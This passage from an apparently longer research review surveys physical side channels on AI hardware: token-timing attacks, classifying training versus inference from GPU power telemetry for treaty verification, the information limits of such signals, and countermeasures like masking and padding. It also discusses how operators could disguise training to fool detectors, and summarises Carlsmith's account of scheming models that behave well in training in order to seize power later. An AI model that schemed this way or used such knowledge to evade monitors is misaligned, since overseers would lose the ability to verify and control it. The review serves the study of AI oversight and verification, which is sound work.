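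Commercial servers also process requests from many people in one batch. Each decode step still produces a token for each active request, so the number of steps should still reflect the answer's length. But each step's duration also depends on the other requests in the batch. Zhang and colleagues expected the signal to survive batching, but their experiments on open models processed one request at a time.

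The software that sends the answer also affects timing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud*, recorded traffic from ten open models on their own server. Even for a single model, the gaps between packets varied with the kind of request, such as maths problems or summaries. The researchers note that these measurements can't separate the time the model spent generating tokens from the effects of the serving software and how it divided the answer into packets. Timing also depends on the model, and *LLMs Have Rhythm* uses the times between tokens to identify which model is answering.

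A classifier trained on a commercial service's response times can become outdated. Carlini and Nasr trained theirs on one day and repeated the attack over a month. The attack kept working on two Claude models, gradually got worse on GPT-4 Turbo, and suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

Providers could remove differences in token timing by sending tokens at a constant rate and filling gaps with empty packets. Carlini and Nasr estimated that sending one token every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. This would hide which tokens were easy to produce, but an observer could still measure the answer's length unless the provider padded that too.

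## Classifying workloads from power telemetry

The response times of a busy service mix the work of many users, which makes any one conversation hard to pick out. Someone inspecting a data centre might only need to know whether its chips are training a model or running an existing one (inference). Several recent studies have tried to tell training from inference using power and similar readings.

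### Why an inspector would ask

From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Some proposals for international agreements go further. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite one by Scher and colleagues that would restrict training above certain thresholds but still allow inference. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), future agreements are likely to limit what operators can do with their AI chips, for example by banning the use of undeclared models. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works.)

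The same chips can do both kinds of work, so counting them wouldn't show which kind they are doing. Reading the operator's programs and data would, but it would also expose valuable weights and users' private text. Power and temperature readings contain neither directly, and Rahman and Tajdari describe them as privacy-preserving. That description is fair for slow, coarse readings but not for every power measurement, since Fu and colleagues roughly estimated a user's age from whole-GPU power under special conditions.

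### The rhythm of training

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

1. The forward pass runs some training text through the model.
2. The backward pass works out how each weight should change to improve the result. These proposed changes are called gradients. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
3. If many GPUs are training one model together, they exchange and combine their gradients.
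4. The optimiser update changes the weights, and the cycle starts again.

GPUs draw more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) explains that this makes the power draw rise and fall periodically. The swings can be very large because the GPUs wait for one another, so their power draw rises and falls together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 66.7 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100s if every GPU alternates between idle and full power. It also cites measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds.

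Power draw also has a rhythm when a model serves many users, but it is much less regular. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the server adds and removes them at every decode step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also point out that separate copies of a model aren't synchronized. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 100 watts, the total varies by 1 megawatt when they vary in step, but typically by only √10,000 × 100 watts, or 10 kilowatts, when they vary independently.

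Rahman and Tajdari also emphasise that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. An inspector who sees only the total energy can't use this difference to tell training from inference without knowing how many tokens the chips processed. The same total could come from training on one million tokens or from inference on three million.

### Where to measure

GPU telemetry is the easiest signal to collect. NVIDIA's cards report it through the NVML software library. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings: power, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the card's connection to the rest of the computer.

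These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could report false ones. To trust them, an inspector would need hardware that protects the readings from alteration and proves where they came from. Kimpson and colleagues say in their study of covert computation that such hardware doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could instead install their own sensors outside the chip.

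| Instrument | Readings per second in these studies | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU telemetry | 1 to 7 | Power, temperature and other readings from each GPU | The operator's software relays the readings |
| Probe on a GPU's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million | Changes in one GPU's current | Inspectors need physical access to the GPU |
| Meter on a building's power supply | 20 (simulated) | Total power of many machines | All the workloads are mixed together |

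### Telemetry from nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected telemetry once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other workloads or states, including cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. They trained a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, to decide whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training.

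The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training stretches and 96.9% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 97.9%. The test runs were not in the classifier's training data, but other runs of the same program usually were. In a separate test on undisguised workloads, the researchers held out one whole program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

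Even this accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 stretches of readings and 100 of them come from training. The classifier would catch about 99 of those but would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if the errors were random, but less if the classifier kept misclassifying the same program.

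To test the classifier on unfamiliar hardware, the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in a table. These scores were often higher than those from training and testing on the same GPU model. For example, a classifier trained and tested only on the laptop card scored 95.1%. A likely reason is that the other GPUs had run many of the same programs, so the classifier had already trained on many of the programs in the test. The variety of hardware also mattered, because classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

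Accuracy falls when an operator disguises training in a way the classifier hasn't seen before. In the hardest cases, it falls to between 43% and 87%.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The coil measures changes in the current but not its steady level. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads.

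The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though its training data included none of the language models it was tested on. Labeling every recording "training" would have been about 55% accurate, since 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

A single GPU has no gradients to exchange with others, so the classifier had to use other signals, the most distinctive of which was the optimiser update. This step moves many weights in and out of memory but does little arithmetic with each, so the current briefly becomes quieter. Every training recording included at least one complete update. An inspector who recorded for five seconds at random might miss the update on a run with longer cycles. The results barely changed when the researchers kept only one in every 256 readings, so the very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary.

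A classifier like this needs examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that doesn't. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the inspector records the current while the GPU does it, and a program later raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, with one 168-million-parameter model on one H200.

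The program detected all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training on the test day. When an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The GPU ran decode for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during decode, but that is too little time to rule out a rate of several per hour.

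An alarm from this program means the GPU is doing undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the GPU did ordinary, undeclared non-AI work. The inspector would have to investigate each alarm, which may have an innocent explanation.

The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out, the program flagged all prefill as undeclared, a mistake that is at least obvious. In another test, the program learned only from decode, but its alarm threshold was set using idle recordings as well. Idling differed so much from decode that the threshold ended up too high, and the program missed all 188 episodes while raising no false alarms. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends supervising the original recordings and regularly testing the monitor with known training, which would have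 exposed this fault. The recordings should also cover several days, because a short recording from one day led the program to flag 29% of decode on other days.

### Looking for the rhythm of a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a lot of work, so Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough. Their detector looks for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Drift makes this rhythm harder to detect. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours.

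The detector divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the strongest path through the frames, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies:

V = [ΣLⱼ(kⱼ) − λΣ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|] / N

kⱼ is the path's position in frame j, in frequency steps, and Lⱼ(kⱼ) is the strength of that frequency relative to the others in the frame, on a logarithmic scale. N is the number of frames, and λ is the penalty for each step, which the researchers set to 1. The detector reports training if the best path's score V is above a threshold.

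In this made-up example with three frames and two neighbouring frequencies, the rhythm speeds up slightly after the first frame:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 cycles per second | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9375 cycles per second | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Staying on the lower frequency gives an average of 1.2, and staying on the higher one gives 2.1. Switching after the first frame gives (3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 − 1) / 3, or about 2.6, even with the penalty of 1. Inference also has strong frequencies in individual frames, but they change from frame to frame, so the best path either incurs more penalties or includes weak frequencies.

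The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. They compared the detector with a simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency:

| Typical drift, in cycles per second | Training detected by following the rhythm | Training detected at a fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 23% |

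At the largest drift they tried, 1.5 cycles per second, the detector still found 96% of the training runs.

A fairly simple meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second lowered it to 32%, because a swing that repeats once a second then averages out. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second.

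All these recordings are simulated. The training part comes from a model of data-centre power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which takes its settings from published measurements. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Ko and Zhu found that the model's output resembled public power traces, but couldn't check this numerically because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with measurements. This is a serious gap because the alarm threshold depends on what inference looks like. If inference in a real data centre were more regular than in the simulation, the false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

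Real inference may sometimes be quite regular. Kimpson and colleagues note that processing a large batch of documents offline could produce a cycle like that of training, as could software unrelated to AI. They also found a slow rhythm in the power of a single A100, caused by the card's own power management. This rhythm should matter less in a large cluster, where the cards' controllers aren't synchronized. The detector may also miss some ordinary training. A run that takes ten seconds per cycle has its main rhythm at 0.1 cycles per second, which is below the detector's search range, although an inspector could extend that range by using longer frames.

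Detection also became less reliable when the simulated operator tried to conceal the training, but the most effective concealment made training much less efficient.

### Identifying a model from power and temperature

The same kind of telemetry can reveal something about a network's architecture. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who shares a cloud GPU with someone else. The attacker uses an ordinary account to read the whole card's temperature and, as in the age experiment, its power.

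The researchers ran eight public language models on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card. They made 100 two-minute recordings per model, measuring power and temperature seven times a second. Larger models generally drew more power and heated the card faster. A classifier identified which of four families a model belonged to with 89% accuracy on average and 95% at best. Half of the models belonged to one family, Google's T5, so always guessing T5 would have scored 50%. For eight image-recognition models, the average accuracy was 84.8%.

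Within a model family, the classifier could also identify details such as the number of attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another) with 100% accuracy. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 attention heads, so the classifier only had to recognise which of four models from its training data was running. The experiment doesn't show that it could determine the number of attention heads in a model it wasn't trained on.

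Running other programs on the card at the same time made little difference. In one test, average accuracy in identifying the model family was still about 89%. The card's temperature could matter more. The researchers let the card cool to 28°C before each recording, which an attacker on a busy cloud server couldn't do, but they argue that cooling wouldn't be necessary when a model runs continuously.

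Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA approved the publication and offered to acknowledge them on its security page. It advised customers to disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided between users, and said it was carefully considering how much more telemetry it could safely provide. An inspector who relies on telemetry would need an exception to this advice. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest limiting access to administrators, which could let an inspector read the sensors while preventing other customers from doing so.

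### Evidence from operating data centres

Measurements from working data centres support the idea that power telemetry can reveal the type of workload. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues, which found that training and inference had systematically different power patterns in Microsoft's Azure data centres, and that inference drew less power. Ko and Zhu cite reports from grid-monitoring organisations that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. This suggests that the regular power swings of training can be strong enough to measure well beyond the building.

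We can't tell from either finding how often a detector would be wrong in a real facility. Measuring that would require long power recordings from many data centres, with a reliable record of what each was doing. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides a public set of GPU power traces for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference, and shows that their shape depends on the model, the hardware and the settings of the serving software. These GPU traces are useful for building detectors but can't replace measurements of a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

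### Which questions telemetry can answer

Telemetry is more useful for identifying the kind of workload than for answering the other five questions in the opening section. It can separate training from inference on the hardware researchers have tested, if the readings are genuine and the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone. For architecture, *Energon* shows only that telemetry can pick out a model from a short list.

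An agreement might also limit how much computation an operator performs, but power is a poor guide to that. In measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on 16-bit numbers, depending mainly on the values. If a meter shows that 100 joules went into arithmetic, the chip could have performed anywhere from 46 trillion to 91 trillion operations. They calculated that, in the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter couldn't rule out undeclared computation equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip works faster in some formats than in others. It fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's operating conditions.

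None of these studies tried to recover weights, the text of a conversation, a hidden instruction or an intention. Their classifiers had the easier task of telling training from inference, which run different programs. A model runs inference with the same weights and the same sequence of operations for each token whether it answers honestly or deceptively, so all the classifiers in this section would give both cases the same label.

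## How much information a physical signal can carry

If an honest and a deceptive answer require the same operations for each token, any difference in power draw per token must come from the numbers the model processes. Those numbers affect individual transistors, and the resulting signal can change a lot before it reaches a meter.

### From the transistor to the meter

A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and a meter on its power cable measures their total current. The reading combines the current from bit flips in one multiplier with the current from thousands of other multipliers, the memory and the rest of the card.

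Capacitors close to the chip then smooth the total by storing a little charge, supplying it in short bursts and refilling more slowly. If a chip alternates between 200 and 400 W every microsecond, a meter on the far side of the capacitors may register a steady 300 W. The laboratory attacks used a probe beside the chip partly because it picks up the activity before most of this smoothing.

The instrument adds its own noise. Electrons in any conductor move at random, which causes small fluctuations in the reading, called thermal noise. This noise covers a wide range of frequencies, so an instrument fast enough to follow rapid changes also picks up more of it.

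Variation in a GPU's clock speed shifts the timing of events in a trace. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, reports that the clock can move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, even during one sustained operation. A step that comes 15 million cycles into a program happens after 10 milliseconds at 1,500 MHz, but after 10.7 milliseconds at 1,400 MHz. An observer who compares many traces at the 10-millisecond mark would then be comparing different steps.

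On a commercial server, a power reading also covers every request in the batch.

### How often GPU sensors take a reading

Most people who measure a GPU's power use its built-in sensor. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested this sensor on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They ran a program that switched between heavy arithmetic and idling at an adjustable rate, and on some cards they compared the sensor's readings with those of an external meter.

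When the program repeated its cycle every 100 milliseconds, an RTX 3090 reported a steady value halfway between the high and low power, so each reading was an average over the full 100 milliseconds. An A100 also gave a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but these swung up and down. Yang and colleagues worked out that each one covered only 25 milliseconds, so the sensor missed the other 75% of the running time.

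| GPU and setting | Time between new readings | Time that each reading averages |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 3090, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |

If a model generates a token every 25 milliseconds, the H100's default reading averages power over about 40 tokens. The "instant" reading covers about one token in four. For one 325-millisecond program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 W, depending on which parts of the program the sensor covered.

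Repetition can fill these gaps. Yang and colleagues ran the same work many times and inserted 25-millisecond pauses so that the sensor covered a different part of the work each time. For a test load with a 100-millisecond cycle, this reduced the standard deviation of the errors from as much as 30% to below 5%. An outside observer can't insert pauses into someone else's program, but repeated runs that start at random times would gradually cover the gaps too.

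Later studies describe similar limits. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's sensors produce about 10 new readings a second, and that researchers often make their test programs run orders of magnitude longer to collect enough of them. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found the one-second average too slow to resolve short periods of decode or small batches. It used a counter of total energy instead, which gives the energy used over a whole period but not how usage varied within it. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) sampled one machine ten times a second and the other only once a second, to limit the load that sampling placed on it.

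AMD's hardware can be faster. *FinGraV* (2024) used a logger on the MI300X that takes a reading every millisecond. Many GPU operations finish in less time than that, so a single run gives at most one reading for each of them, and *FinGraV* had to combine many runs to build a profile. Small differences in running time then made it hard to tell which part of the operation each reading came from. Software can also limit how often readings are taken. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that an energy counter on AMD's chips updates about every millisecond, but a program that reads 24 sensors in turn can't read it that often.

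### How many traces an observer needs

Correlation analysis looks for the guess whose predictions best match the recorded signal. With too few traces, a wrong guess can match best by luck. A standard rule estimates how many traces are enough:

n = 3 + 8 (z / ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))²

Here n is the number of traces, r is the correlation between the signal and the correct predictions, and z depends on how confident the attacker wants to be. With z = 3.72, any one wrong guess has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the correct one.

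The rule comes from a test for the difference between two correlations, which the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* covers. The test converts each correlation r into F = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), because the random error in F has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever r is. The attacker compares F for the correct guess with F for a wrong guess whose true correlation is zero, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 / (n − 3)). Requiring F for the correct guess to be z times this standard deviation and solving for n gives the rule.

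For small correlations, ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) is close to 2r, so the rule becomes roughly n = 28 / r². Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

Other circuits weaken the correlation between an attacker's prediction and the total signal. Suppose a chip has N multipliers whose signals vary independently and by the same amount, and the attacker can predict one of them perfectly. That multiplier accounts for 1/N of the variance in the total, so the correlation between the prediction and the total is 1/√N.

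| Multipliers running at once | Correlation | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | about 95 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 2,750 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 277,000 |

It also shows why the attack on tensor cores used the sum of predictions for 16 results. Predicting 16 of the 10,000 multipliers instead of one raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.04, so the attack needs about a sixteenth as many traces.

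The z an attacker needs also depends on the number of candidates. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) gives the example of one byte of a cryptographic key, which has 256 possible values. With z = 3.72, the chance that any of the 255 wrong values ranks above the correct one is at most 2.6%. For a 16-bit weight with 35,000 candidates, the same z would leave three or four wrong candidates ranked above the correct one on average, even if all the wrong candidates were unrelated to the signal. The attacker would therefore need a larger z and more traces.

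An attacker can feasibly collect 277,000 traces for a weight because it doesn't change between runs. A hidden state may occur only once, in which case the attacker has to recognise it from a single noisy trace, even after profiling.

### Bits per second

Information theory gives a limit that no classifier can exceed, however good it is. For a signal with random, normally distributed noise, the limit is the channel capacity:

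C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the measurement covers, and is at most half the number of readings per second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal's variations divided by the power of the noise.

A sensor that takes 10 readings a second has a bandwidth of 5 Hz. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, the capacity is 5 × log₂(101), or about 33 bits per second. At 40 tokens a second, that is less than one bit per token.

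Storing the 2,048 numbers of a LLaMA-3.2-1B hidden state in 16 bits each takes 32,768 bits. The numbers are partly predictable from one another, so the hidden state contains less information than this, but it is still far more than the sensor could convey while the model writes one token. Other questions need much less:

| What the observer wants to know | Bits needed, at most | Shortest possible time at 33 bits per second |
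|---|---|---|
| Which of two instructions the model has | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Which of 50 words it wrote | 5.6 | 0.2 seconds |
| Which of 128,256 tokens it wrote | 17 | 0.5 seconds |
| All the numbers in one hidden state | 32,768 | 16 minutes |

These times assume a sender who encodes the message as efficiently as possible, which a language model doesn't do. Most of the variation in its power draw is unrelated to what the observer wants to learn.

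Even a cooperative sender may fall well short of the limit. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues wrote a program that sent data through a GPU's power draw by switching between arithmetic and idling in half-second slots. A program in a separate MIG instance read the power of the whole card and recovered all 25,920 bits without an error. If each slot carried one bit, the data rate was two bits per second.

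A fast probe has a much higher limit. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded about 500 million samples per second, which corresponds to a bandwidth of 250 MHz. Even if the noise were 100 times as strong as the signal, the capacity over the 22.5 milliseconds of one scoring step would be about 80,000 bits. In principle, one could therefore estimate a whole hidden state from such a trace, but not from a few readings of a GPU's power sensor.

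An observer may still be able to answer a yes-or-no question with a slow sensor by adding up evidence over time. Suppose one instruction makes a model draw 1 W more than another on average, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 W. A single reading gives almost no information about which instruction the model has. An observer who averages 100 readings, taken over ten seconds, can pick the right instruction about 69% of the time. With 1,600 readings, which take 160 seconds, this rises to about 98%.

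Averaging power readings can distinguish instructions only if the observer knows in advance what average to expect for each one and the errors in the readings are independent. If the room warms up and the power drifts by 5 W, taking more readings won't average out the drift. The instruction must also shift the average in the same direction throughout. An intention that affected only a few tokens might never give the observer 1,600 useful readings.

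### What the activations already contain

The data-processing inequality limits what a trace can reveal in another way. Suppose that a secret S, such as a hidden instruction, affects a model's activations A, and that the trace T depends on the secret only through those activations. Then

I(S; T) ≤ I(S; A)

where I(S; T) is the information, in bits, that the trace gives about the secret. The trace can't contain more information about the secret than the full set of activations does.

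Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss, which is worth one bit. Someone who reads the activations can identify the result correctly 90% of the time, which amounts to 0.53 bits of information. A power trace gives a noisy copy of that reading, and the copy differs from the reading 20% of the time. Someone who has only the trace identifies the result correctly 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), which amounts to 0.17 bits.

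Fu and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret their replays of expert routing. A replay can't carry more information about the instruction than the routing record it came from. They sent a summary of that record between MIG instances. It arrived without errors, and a classifier identified the instruction with 86.1% accuracy, the same as before transmission.

A particular classifier can still do better on the trace than on the activity that produced it. In one of the memory-traffic replays, accuracy was 77.8% on the planned schedule of transfers and 80.6% on the observer's measured delays. The difference is only five of 180 requests and could easily be chance. But a classifier can also miss information in its input, as happened with the networks given raw electromagnetic traces instead of spectrograms.

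In principle, an owner who can read the activations therefore learns nothing more about the model's instructions or intentions from a power meter. Analyzing the activations can also take little computation. On the last hidden state of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a trained weight and adds up the results, takes 2,048 multiplications per token. The model already uses 263 million per token to score its vocabulary. The owner still has to find a probe that works, but a power trace would also need a trained classifier, and that classifier would have less information to use.

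An owner who reads only one layer doesn't have all of A, so a trace could in theory contain information that this layer lacks. In that case, it would make sense to read more layers.

An outside verifier may not have the true activations, because the operator can withhold them or supply false ones. The inequality compares the trace with the true activations and doesn't cover an operator's report of them. If an operator reports that a GPU was idle but a trusted meter shows that it drew 400 W, the reading reveals activity that the report concealed, even though it can't show what the GPU was computing.

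Software reports can also be wrong by accident. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported that it was running at 54.27% of the chips' maximum speed, while counters built into the hardware measured 25.58%. The software had miscounted the operations in an unusual type of network. The counters wouldn't satisfy a verifier who distrusts the operator, because they are also inside the machine, but the case shows why it is useful to have a measurement that doesn't depend on the program under inspection.

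### Changing the board, the model or the software

A classifier trained on traces from one machine learns that machine's peculiarities along with the signal. Even two cards of the same model can report different power for the same work. Yang and colleagues found that the error of NVIDIA's sensor was usually within 5% of the true power but varied from card to card, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. On a 700 W GPU, a 5% error is 35 W, much larger than the 1 W difference in the earlier example. Each card's error was very consistent, so an observer who profiles and attacks the same card can largely ignore it.

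A software update can change a power trace even if the chip and network stay the same. Until early 2023, the default power reading on an RTX 3090 was an average over one second. Version 530 of NVIDIA's driver shortened the window to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored the one-second average. A classifier that relied on fast changes in power could have worked under version 530 and failed under the later ones.

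Formulas for estimating energy have the same problem. *Towards Accurate and Reliable Energy Measurement of NLP Models* (Cao, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2020) compared a popular software tool's estimates with readings from a meter between the wall socket and the computer. The tool combined processor, GPU and memory use in a fixed formula. Its average error ranged from 26% to 47% across four language models, and the pattern of errors changed with a second GPU or a different computer. The tool also estimated that one model used 25% more energy than another, when the true difference was 13%.

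New content can reduce accuracy as much as new hardware can. Fu and colleagues ran their power replay twice, using the same board design and classification method but different code repositories each time. Averaging five requests, they identified the agent's instruction in 36 of 36 cases the first time and 27 of 36 the second. The power readings matched the routing about equally well in both experiments (correlations of 0.882 and 0.883), so measurement quality probably doesn't explain the drop. Each test used only six repositories, and the instruction may have had a less distinctive effect on the second set.

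A classifier can also stop working when the model or runtime changes, as probably happened to the timing attack on GPT-3.5. A new version of a model has different weights, so the same sentence produces different activations. A new runtime may keep the activations almost the same but perform the operations in a different order or combine the experts' work into a fixed sequence.

A classifier transfers more easily when the difference between the classes is large and has the same cause everywhere. Training a neural network involves a backward pass on every GPU, which may be why the workload classifier trained on eight GPU models did so well on the ninth. There is no comparable reason to expect one hidden instruction to change power in the same way on two different models. Researchers have to test whether a classifier transfers by using boards, days and software versions that were absent from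 its training data.

### Masking, padding and constant-time execution

Operators can make a signal less informative, whether to protect users from an eavesdropper or to hide something from an inspector. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (2004) describes a way to calculate how much such measures increase the number of traces an attacker needs, so that chip designers can compare them before building anything. (DPA, differential power analysis, is a family of attacks that includes correlation analysis.)

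Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts, called shares. To hide −3, a program might store 4 and −7 in one run and −12 and 9 in the next. Real implementations use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each share on its own is completely random. An attacker has to combine the signals from both shares. If the correlation for each share is 0.1, the combined correlation is roughly 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the number of traces the attacker needs rises from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Because the correlations multiply, masking works best when the signal is already noisy.

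The amount of extra computation depends on the operation. A program can multiply −3 by a weight of 2 by doubling its shares, 4 and −7, separately, since 2 × 4 + 2 × (−7) = −6, but this takes two multiplications instead of one. Applying ReLU to each share separately gives the wrong result, because the outputs, 4 and 0, add up to 4, whereas ReLU of −3 is 0. The program needs a longer procedure that never brings the two shares together, and a neural network applies functions like ReLU at every layer.

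Shuffling performs operations in a random order. If a multiplication can happen at any of ten moments, the correlation at each moment falls to about a tenth, and an attacker who looks at one moment needs about 100 times as many traces. Adding up the measurements from all ten moments reduces this to about ten times. Deliberate noise also lowers the correlation, but the circuits that produce it use power. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Moradi, Mischke and Paar, 2011) tested masking, shuffling and added noise on an FPGA and found that these countermeasures increased the number of traces an attack needs.

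Padding adds dummy work until every case looks the same. If a layer needs between six and nine experts depending on the input, and seven on average, a padded program always runs nine, about 29% more than the average. This extra work grows with the gap between the average and the worst case. When Fu and colleagues padded their replay on the circuit board to a constant level, a rough measure of the energy in the power signal rose by about 69%.

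Constant-time execution means a program takes the same steps, and the same time, whatever the secret is. *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology (Nagpal, 2024), lists it alongside changes to the algorithm and to the protocol (the rules for how a device is used). Constant-time execution doesn't hide the values themselves, as the experiment with private facts in a recurrent state showed.

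Constant-time execution of a language model would also mean giving up many of the methods that make it fast. Skipping zeros, running only the chosen experts, guessing several tokens ahead and reusing cached prompts all save time by doing less work for some inputs than for others. An operator could use these methods and hide only their effect on timing, for example by sending tokens at a fixed rate, but the chip's power draw would still vary with the work.

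## Landauer's principle and the claimed energy cost of deception

Padding and masking can weaken a signal because the signal depends on how a particular chip and program work. But under Landauer's principle in physics, erasing information releases heat on every chip. If deception always erased more information than honesty, no operator could avoid the extra heat.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

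1. To deceive someone, a system has to keep track of the truth as well as the lie.
2. It therefore processes more information than an honest system would.
3. Processing information costs energy, by Landauer's principle.
4. Deception therefore leaves a measurable excess in energy use.

The philosopher Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes the strongest case for the first two steps, without appealing to thermodynamics. It is about models that behave well in training only to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goals, and then keep checking whether it is safe to stop pretending. If it also sabotages its work, it has to hide that too. Carlsmith adds that lying in general takes extra work, since a murderer has to invent details about the night of the crime and keep them consistent, while an innocent person can describe it from memory.

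*Deception I ain't got time for that* starts from a similar premise, that deceptive programs must use some computation to plan their deception. It considers whether a training process that favours fast programs would therefore select against deceptive ones. Neither work proposes measuring power to detect deception.

*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) offers a formal version of the third step, in which each operation in a chain of inference requires at least kT ln 2 of energy. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) makes the broader claim that a system must expend energy to acquire, maintain or erase information. Landauer's principle supports this claim for erasing information, but not for acquiring or maintaining it.

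### Deriving the bound

Suppose a memory is in state x with probability p(x). Its Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain its state is, is

S = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Wolpert (2019), in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, derives Landauer's bound by comparing this entropy before and after an erasure:

1. A random bit is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, so its entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.693.
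2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Its state is then certain, so its entropy is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, so the erasure must release, on average, at least

Q ≥ kT ln 2

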